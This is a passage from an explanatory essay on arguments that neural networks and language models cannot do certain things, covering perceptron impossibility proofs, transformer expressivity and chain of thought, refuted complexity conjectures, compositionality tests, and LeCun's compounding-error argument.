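The perceptrons in the book are more powerful than a single unit. Each has a set of detectors that examine parts of a grid of black and white points and output 0 or 1. One threshold unit then weighs these outputs. Training changes the weights but not the detectors. A detector that could examine the whole grid could compute the answer by itself, so Minsky and Papert asked how much of the grid individual detectors need to examine.

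Minsky and Papert studied several tasks, including parity, the task of deciding whether the number of black points is odd. XOR is parity for two points. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity on a grid of n points only if at least one of its detectors takes input from all n.

The proof assumes that no detector depends on more than k points. Parity does not depend on where the black points are, so averaging the unit's total over every rearrangement of the points leaves all the answers correct. The averaged total depends only on the number of black points, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must be at or below the threshold θ when m is 0, above θ when m is 1, at or below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n, the total number of points. It therefore crosses θ n times. A polynomial of degree at most k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n.

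Another task was connectedness, deciding whether the black points form a single piece. If each detector covers only a small region, the XOR proof works again. It can use a figure with three long horizontal lines, one above another. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If one stroke goes up and the other goes down, the figure is a single piece. If both go up, the bottom line is disconnected, and if both go down, the top line is.

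Because no detector covers both ends, changing the left stroke from up to down adds a fixed amount a to the total, whatever the right end looks like, and changing the right stroke adds a fixed amount b. If t is the further amount the total needs to reach the threshold when both strokes are up, the perceptron must satisfy 0 ≤ t, a > t, b > t and a + b ≤ t, which are the XOR conditions with new letters. Minsky and Papert also proved a harder result, that detectors free to use points anywhere on the grid must cover more and more points as the grid grows.

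The book's cover shows two similar spirals, only one of which is a single piece. People can't tell which at a glance either, and have to trace the lines. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary program that works one step at a time can easily check whether a figure is connected. Their limit therefore applied to one kind of parallel machine, and they presented it that way.

### The guess about more layers

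Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, so nobody who knew the field could think that XOR was beyond networks with several layers. But researchers lacked a good way to train such networks. For a single layer of adjustable weights, Rosenblatt's learning rule is certain to find weights that fit the examples if such weights exist. Researchers had no equivalent rule for several layers.

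Minsky and Papert saw no reason to suppose that this guarantee, or the perceptron's other attractions, would carry over to more layers. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They labelled this as a guess, but it appeared in a book full of proofs. It also came close to the "unthinkable fallacy" that Papert had accused Dreyfus of a year earlier.

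In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards from the error in the output to find how each weight should change. They used it to train multilayer networks on XOR and parity, among other tasks, and said Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced. Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because it can settle on weights that fit badly. Minsky and Papert were therefore right that the guarantee would not carry over, but wrong to think multilayer networks would be of little use without it. In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, they replied that success on small problems was little evidence of success on large ones. This objection was reasonable at the time, and answering it required much larger networks.

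### How much the book mattered

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved in the controversy over *Perceptrons*. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he disputed the popular story that the book killed research on neural networks for over a decade. He found that researchers disagreed at the time about what the proofs meant for the field. He argued that the view that neural networks had to be abandoned prevailed because it justified the position of rule-based AI, which was becoming an established discipline with its own funding and authorities. When neural networks came back in the 1980s, their supporters rewrote the history to suit the new situation.

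The philosopher Istvan Berkeley also challenged the popular story in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (1997). Research continued through the 1970s, for example by Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. There were also other reasons for a decline: computers were slow, no method for training several layers was widely known, and Rosenblatt died in 1971.

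But the book was not neutral. Papert admitted in 1988 that some hostility lay behind it, and that he and Minsky had thought perceptrons were wasting money and effort. It is hard to say how much research the book prevented, since nobody knows what the field would have done without it. The error in reasoning is easier to establish, because the theorems were about one layer of adjustable weights and the pessimism about several layers was a hunch.

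### Why a transformer that answers at once has few steps

A game starts with a ball under one of five cups. Someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth", and then asks where the ball is. The obvious method is to follow the ball one swap at a time, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps.

A transformer that must give its answer straight after reading the list cannot work like this. It processes all the tokens at the same time, layer by layer, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out only about 100 steps in sequence. The number of steps stays the same however long the list is, although a longer list means more work in each step.

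Theorists compare such a model with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under two conditions. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n^3, and the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay below a fixed length, however long the input is. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. A TC0 circuit is like a huge office where everyone works at once but has to finish in, say, ten rounds. Such circuits can do a lot, including multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers.

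*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about transformers. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with a precision that grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, every problem it can solve in one pass lies in TC0. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and connects them. If the precision stays fixed as the input grows, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits lack the majority gates allowed in TC0.

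The cup game probably lies outside TC0. Tracking rearrangements of five objects is a standard example of a problem that seems to need more rounds as the list gets longer. But the number of rounds grows slowly. Workers can combine swaps 1 and 2 while others combine swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds and about a million take twenty. A discussion of these results on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) included the remark that even a "shallow" model has hundreds of layers. A real model could therefore have enough layers for every list that fits in its input, even if the theorem guarantees failure on long enough lists.

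### What changes when the model writes out its steps

Chain of thought removes the fixed limit on the number of steps, because each new token comes from another pass through all the layers. The model can write the ball's position after the first swap, read it back, write the position after the second, and so on.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, depending on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n. In the table, "about log n" means that doubling n adds a fixed number of steps.

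| Written steps | Rough number for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with very little working memory |
| About n | 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the cup game |
| About n^2 | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
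| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

A few intermediate steps add little to what a transformer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would make solvable, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result that places such transformers back in TC0. The larger gain seems to come from a linear number of steps.

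Merrill and Sabharwal prove that polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log in which each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position. It then uses attention to find the last time the machine was there and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

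Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result with circuits. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision that writes T steps of chain of thought can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, even if the gates form one long chain. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Parallel machines can quickly do the first, which was adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division. Theorists believe that the other three have to be done largely in sequence: combining rearrangements, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit. The models needed only a few layers to do these three with chain of thought, but without it they either needed many layers or failed.

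A transformer can also get more steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) studies transformers that feed their internal numbers back into themselves without turning them into words. Such a model can update every part of a calculation at once, so if it is wide enough, it could use the pairing method on the cup game and need only about ten repetitions for 1,024 swaps. Chain of thought has a different advantage, which is that the model can choose its tokens at random and so use sampling to estimate some quantities that would be too hard to calculate exactly. A limit on one of these designs may therefore not apply to the other.

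According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with no cap on its chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, even with the kind of attention that real models use. So transformers in general can run any algorithm. Actual models have limited room for text (the survey gives 256,000 tokens as an example), and even a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take too much computation. But these are limits on resources, and ordinary computers also have finite memory and time.

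### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

Researchers have proved that one-pass transformers stay inside TC0, but nobody has proved that the cup game lies outside it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC0 contains every problem in P. If it does, the TC0 theorem does not exclude any problem that computers can solve efficiently. That would astonish most experts, because every efficient calculation, however sequential it looks, could then be done in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Still, the claim that transformers cannot track swaps without chain of thought depends on TC0 being smaller than the class it is usually compared with, and people who quote the claim often leave out this condition.

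Some limits can be proved without any conjecture about complexity. AC0 provably excludes majority and parity, so a one-pass transformer with fixed precision cannot compute parity on inputs of every length. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers must become much wider as its input grows to apply a certain chain of functions in one pass, though chain of thought makes the task easy. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also rely on no conjecture about complexity, but they assume a slightly idealised transformer, whose attention weighs some tokens equally and ignores the rest, and which rescales its internal numbers a little more flexibly than usual.

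Two cases in October 2026 showed that widely believed conjectures can be false. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The result also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis.

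Many impossibility results had assumed that the stronger hypothesis was true, including one about transformers. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles, Pruthuvi Wijewardena and Chinmay Hegde proved that, if it is true, attention needs time proportional to the square of the input length. Their theorem is still correct, but because the hypothesis is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to think that attention must be this slow. Attention may still need that much time, but showing this would take a different argument.

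The other case was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n^2 steps for a list of n numbers, and most experts thought no method could reduce the exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft that Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier about why people believed this. He cited his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed, though he said their failure was not mathematical evidence. Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) then gave a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

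How much such surprises should lower confidence in other conjectures is a matter of judgement. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson cut his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. That proof does not settle the questions about transformers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits built from addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the new technique cannot separate the traditional classes.

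These cases also show that a theorem about ever larger inputs may mean little in practice. Both beliefs were false as theorems, but they are close to true for any input that will ever exist. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the new 3-SAT algorithm just tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. For 3SUM with a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n^2.

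### A function can exist without being learned

All these results are about what a network can represent, not whether it can learn to do so. Rosenblatt's perceptron can learn anything it can represent, because his rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist. In larger networks, suitable weights can exist but be hard to find. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even for a network of three threshold units, deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no fast method works in every case unless P equals NP.

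Merrill and Sabharwal note that proving a transformer with chain of thought can solve a problem does not show that it can learn to use the intermediate steps well. A person can write down weights that make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, but gradient-based training on ordinary text may never come near them. The Turing-completeness of transformers is therefore a poor reason to expect more training to fix a particular failure.

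A proof that no suitable weights exist is more informative, since no amount of training can find them. But it rules out only exact success on inputs of every length. Fixed-precision transformers provably cannot compute parity for all lengths in one pass, yet in experiments by Li and colleagues, a single layer was enough to learn it on inputs of limited length. Similarly, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), by Bingbin Liu and colleagues, found that shallow transformers learned to track a changing state in far fewer stages than the obvious method needs, though their solutions tended to break on unfamiliar inputs.

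A model that follows 1,000 swaps correctly and fails at a billion works well enough for a user, unlike one that could follow a billion with the right weights but learned to guess after ten. No one can predict from expressivity theorems alone which of the two a trained model will be. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to trained models is a central challenge for the field.

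### Gödel's theorem and human minds

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem to argue that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. The statement is, in effect, that those rules cannot prove it. Lucas argued that a machine follows such a set of rules, so there is a truth it cannot prove, but that a person can reason from outside the rules and see that the statement is true.

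Armstrong and colleagues treat this argument as depending on a hidden assumption about people. Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To go further, a person has to know that the machine's rules are consistent, which is very hard to tell for rules complicated enough to describe a mind. Lucas also needed human reasoning to be consistent. He argued that people's contradictions are slips that they correct when they notice them, but a machine could correct its slips too.

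The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. Lucas has a blind spot much like the machine's, but nobody would conclude from it that he is less intelligent than his readers.

### How to read an impossibility theorem

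Six questions help to find out what a theorem about AI really excludes.

1. Which systems does it cover? The word "transformer" in a title may mean a model that answers in one pass, with fixed precision and no tools. A chatbot that reasons in writing or runs a program falls outside that definition.

2. Which resources does it hold fixed? A theorem may fix the number of layers while the input grows without end. The useful follow-up is how long the input has to be before the limit matters, and many proofs give no figure.

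3. Does it need an unproved conjecture? If so, the limit is at most as certain as the conjecture, and belief in the conjecture may rest mainly on failed attempts to disprove it.

4. Does it exclude approximate success? A single threshold unit with both weights at 1 and θ at 0.5 gets three of the four XOR cases right. With parity on a large grid, by contrast, a threshold unit that sees the points one at a time can do little better than chance. Only a separate proof can show which of these situations applies.

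5. Is it about the worst case or the typical one? 3-SAT is among the standard hard problems, but commercial programs routinely solve practical puzzles of this kind with millions of variables. Likewise, proofs that hallucination is unavoidable show that errors must occur somewhere, which leaves open how often users will meet them.

6. Do people fall under it too? Somebody who has to answer at a glance cannot follow 1,000 swaps or tell the two spirals apart. With a pencil and enough time they can do both, so a fair comparison gives the machine something to write on as well.

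## Arguments from how neural networks work

Most claims that neural networks can never do something are not backed by a theorem. People describe how a network works, or how it was trained, and conclude that it could not reason, understand or write at length. They usually don't show why the mechanism would prevent the ability. These arguments are attractive because they seem to settle the matter without testing.

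Three arguments from how neural networks work have shaped the debate about language models. The first is that networks cannot recombine familiar parts by rule, the second is that predicting the next word cannot produce understanding, and the third is that small errors must ruin any long text they generate.

### Recombining parts by rule

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this property, systematicity, counts against neural networks as models of the mind. On their account, thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and the mind combines the parts by rule (compositionality), so whoever can form one thought can form the other. A network, they argued, has only units and weighted connections, and someone could wire it to represent only one of the thoughts as easily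 as both.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma. If a network lacks parts that combine by rule, it cannot account for systematic thought. If it has them, it merely implements a symbolic system and explains nothing new. Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about what explains human thought, so the second possibility did not weaken their case. But it means that a network might be capable of systematic thought, which is all that matters to someone asking what machines will be able to do. To turn the argument into a prediction, they would have had to show that training never produces such a network.

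The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later made a version of the argument that was easier to test. He argued that the usual networks generalise well to cases like their training examples but do not learn rules that hold for every case. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with SCAN, a set of about 20,900 simple commands paired with the actions they call for, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

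| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | About 90% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test the networks saw "jump" only by itself, but they saw "walk twice", "run twice" and many other combinations. A person would work out "jump twice" at once, but the networks almost never did. This was good evidence for Marcus's view of those networks. However, the same kind of network scored 90% on "turn left", compared with 1% on "jump", because of what the training data happened to contain. Commands such as "walk left" also involve turning left, so the networks had practised that action in many combinations.

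Transformers have since reached good to perfect accuracy on SCAN and similar tests, according to Millière and Buckner, some with changes to the architecture and others with only additional training examples. In 2023, Lake and Baroni found another way, training a standard transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. In each one, the network saw a few examples, perhaps showing that "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means doing something three times, and then had to interpret new combinations such as "dax fep". The words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising them did not help, and the network had to learn how to work out meanings and combine them.

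Lake and Baroni compared the network with 25 people on a task of this kind. People gave the answer that followed the rules 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%, and the two made similar mistakes. The network also solved SCAN's "jump" test almost perfectly. Only the training had changed, so this limitation was fixable in the sense used here. But the network still failed on commands longer than those it had trained on, so the result does not show that it had learned the rules in full generality.

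### A bet about pictures

The same dispute came up when programs began to draw pictures from written descriptions. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which tended to include the right objects but mix up their relations. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems. A commenter called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving these problems might be as hard as building human-level AI.

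They bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image generator available:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
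- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator had ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed that Google's Imagen had won the bet. Readers objected, and professional image raters at the data-labelling company Surge AI disagreed with Alexander about two of the three pictures. For instance, the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe. Alexander withdrew the claim and waited.

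| Date | Model | Prompts it got right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern confirmed the win |

GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Alexander was therefore right about the bet, but even by his own scoring it took about two and a half years rather than the "few months" he had expected in 2022. The scores also depended on details of the rules. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right in September 2022 and a third in its eleventh picture, but the terms allowed only ten.

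It is less clear how much the bet shows about compositionality. Chen, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, expected Alexander to win by 2025 but questioned how well the bet measured understanding, because the prompts were not very detailed. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can fix known examples without fixing the general problem. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, it failed four times in a row.

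Alexander had also found a prompt it failed on, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, and expected models to handle such prompts once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted that he could not prove this.

Marcus was right that five prompts are a small sample from an enormous family of possible scenes. He also predicted that people would easily find such failures at the end of 2027, and blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs". But a handful of failures by one model does not show that the limitations are inherent, since the failures fit Alexander's explanation equally well. By April 2026 a newer model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, could draw a more complicated scene, with a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut riding the pelican and a horse riding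 the astronaut (Willison, 2026). One picture does not settle the prediction either, but a horse riding an astronaut was the example Marcus had used against image generators in 2022.

### The 2026 case for a structural limit

Some researchers still regard failures to recombine parts as inherent. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neither scale nor engineering refinements will remove them. Their evidence includes the SCAN results and a finding that models that could solve competition mathematics failed to chain two grade-school problems together.

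Eponon and colleagues take their main argument from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, and it is better than a list of failures. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre and had to assume separately that Mercury and Venus stay close to the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's system this follows from the layout, because both planets have smaller orbits than the Earth. Eponon and colleagues compare today's networks to Ptolemy's system. A network may recombine parts systematically after the right training, or with chain of thought, but nothing in its architecture guarantees that it will. They propose a design with separate modules for reasoning, identity and memory, and think systematic behaviour would follow from it.

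If this is right, it explains why success on one test is a poor guide to the next. But "does not guarantee" is much weaker than "cannot", since a network may behave systematically even if its design does not guarantee it. Aizawa also showed that symbolic systems have the same gap. A program can build sentences from parts by rule and still allow "John loves Mary" while forbidding "Mary loves John". By this standard, every programmable computer has the defect, even one running a perfectly systematic program. Later networks have outperformed those whose SCAN scores Eponon and colleagues cite as confirmation, and some of the improvement came from changes in training alone.

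### "It only predicts the next word"

In its basic training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Many people conclude from this that it cannot understand anything. The linguists Bender and Koller make the most careful argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn what people intend to communicate.

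They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say in reply to similar messages, and A accepts it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are and cannot help.

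Bender and Koller described this emergency to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice in such situations. That does not refute Bender and Koller's argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They said that photographs paired with text, or tests showing what a piece of computer code should produce, could provide some grounding, meaning a connection between words and the world. The training of today's chatbots includes images and human ratings of their answers, so people who use the octopus argument against them are applying it to systems it doesn't cover.

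Even for a model trained only on text, the argument doesn't show that seeing one side of a relation leaves it with no information about the other. People write about coconuts because they have handled them, and their texts mention that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and hurt when they land on someone. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while a language model is trained on text that includes engineering manuals and advice on surviving bear attacks. Bender and Koller replied that the quantity of text makes no difference, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising is the only alternative to grasping meaning. A model that has learned general patterns can answer a question it has never seen, as Claude did with the king's suit.

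Their argument is also hard to test. They acknowledged that accurate translation by a system trained only on separate texts in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that one might instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who responds this way each time a model succeeds will never have to give up the claim, but the claim will no longer predict which tasks a model will fail.

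The argument does hold for one part of meaning. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Diego Marconi, separate the ability to relate words to other words from the ability to relate them to things. Language models are good at the first, which includes paraphrase, definition and drawing conclusions. The second includes picking out a coconut from several objects on a table, which a model that receives only text cannot do because it cannot see the table. Some philosophers think such a model can still refer to coconuts, much as people refer to distant planets they know only through other people's words.

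Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, dismisses the objection more quickly. He argues that to use the word "justice" correctly, a model only has to master the word's relations to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words, and that whether this amounts to human-like understanding is irrelevant. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants a useful program, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who were asking about understanding.

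### Pianos, brains and predictions

The shorter version of the argument, that a model is "just" predicting tokens or multiplying matrices, commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from a low-level description of a system that it lacks a higher-level ability. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. A brain, similarly, is a collection of firing neurons. These descriptions are true, but they don't settle what the system can do, because that depends on how the parts work together.

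Such a description can still support the conclusion when combined with evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability. Millière and Buckner think that facts about a network's architecture, training objective, size and data are often not enough to show this, because much depends on what the network has learned. Researchers therefore have to test trained models and examine what happens inside them.

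They do take one worry behind the slogan seriously, which is that a language model might retrieve its answers from its training text. It would then resemble a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which passes for human because a large team has stored a good answer to everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers agree that Block's machine would not be intelligent. Unlike the slogan, the worry about language models is a hypothesis that researchers can test, for instance with questions whose answers the training text cannot contain.

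*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains when facts about how a model works or was trained count against its having an ability. Some critics argue that we needn't credit a model with the ability, because next-token prediction already explains the behaviour. This argument works only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and if the explanation without the ability is better.

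When a model completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", predicting the next word is a logic problem. The model may have reasoned in order to predict the word, so saying that it predicted the next word doesn't rule out reasoning. But when a model reports that it is in pain, its training plausibly explains the report whether or not it feels anything, because the training text is full of people describing their pain. Being trained to predict text is therefore a good reason to doubt a model's reports of pain but a poor reason to doubt its logical reasoning.

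It is simpler to explain a model's output as token prediction than to credit the model with an ability, but Grzankowski and colleagues object that the simpler explanation gives us very little information. "It predicts tokens" fits every output a model could produce, right or wrong. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe is riskier and more useful, because it predicts success on new stories about people with false beliefs. The rival hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, predicts failure when somebody changes the details. Both are compatible with next-token prediction, so we can't use that description to choose between them.

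Other critics, such as Bender and Koller on meaning, argue that the training rules out the ability altogether. They have to show that the ability requires a certain kind of history and that the model lacks that history. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is hard to show, because cognitive scientists seldom know what an ability requires. They also point out that a model might learn to represent what people want while learning to predict what they write, or from the ratings people give its answers.

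Arguments from mechanism sometimes lead to testable predictions. The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models, because they merely find patterns, learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally well. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on two altered versions. One version reversed every sentence. The other placed the negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even, a kind of rule that no human language is known to use.

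The models learned ordinary English best. On reversed English, their prediction error was up to 2.25 times as high. The odd-or-even rule was clearly harder on a small dataset but made almost no difference on a larger one. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Still, an earlier study by Julie Kallini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 had more trouble with impossible languages. It was reasonable to infer from "it finds patterns" that these models learn all languages equally well, but that looks false for the models people have tested.

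### Does one wrong token ruin a long text?

The argument from compounding errors looks more rigorous because it includes a formula. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made it famous in 2023. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his short version. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that do not write one token after another.

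If p is the probability that a token is right (p = 1 − e), all T tokens of a text are right with probability p^T. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, works this out for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long article. Since p^T equals e^(T ln p), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, the results are:

- With p = 0.9999, ln p is about −0.0001. Multiplying by 10,000 gives −1, and the text is right with a probability of about 37%.
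- With p = 0.999, ln p is about −0.001. Multiplying by 10,000 gives −10, and the probability is about 0.005%.

One error in a thousand tokens sounds excellent, yet on these assumptions only about one long text in 20,000 would be free of errors.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't justify the word "doomed". Reducing the error rate tenfold lets a model write ten times as much with the same chance of success. To get 10,000 tokens right nine times out of ten, a model would need an error rate of about one in 95,000 tokens. That is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule out achieving it through training, or set a length at which every model must fail.

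The formula also assumes that every token carries the same risk, independently of the others. LeCun's slides stated the independence assumption, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, but people who repeat the argument often leave it out. In real text the risk is very uneven. Almost any model will get the next word right after "the United States of", while the choice of method at the start of a proof can determine whether the proof succeeds. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a small number of such key tokens, and that this number grows more slowly than the text. Suppose 10,000 tokens include 100 difficult ones, each right with probability 0.999, and the rest are practically certain. The whole text is then right with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%. If all 10,000 tokens were as risky as the difficult ones, the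 probability would be about 0.005%.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can also raise the predicted failure rate, because a language model reads its own mistakes and may build on them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of this, in which the failure rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t − 1). Here q is the rate without earlier errors and c measures how much each earlier error hurts. With c at 1%, the hundredth step is about 2.7 times as likely to fail as the first. Nobody has fitted these numbers to data, but *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured a build-up of errors in generated text and suggested that it helps explain why models such as GPT-2 drifted into repetition.

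The more important assumption is that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends the decline with length in a formal proof, but only by making this assumption. It is true for some tasks, since a model that has sent an email or deleted a file cannot take that back by writing more text. But a model working on a mathematics problem can write a wrong line, detect the error and redo that part, so its text can contain a wrong token and still end with the right answer.

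Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model with recovery, in which the text is either on track or off track at any moment. It goes off track with probability e per token, and once off track it returns with probability r per token. In the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. For example, if e is 0.001 and r is 0.01, that fraction is about 91%, and it does not fall further as the text grows. If r is zero, the result is LeCun's formula. So the dispute is about the size of r, which people have to measure and which will differ between models and tasks.

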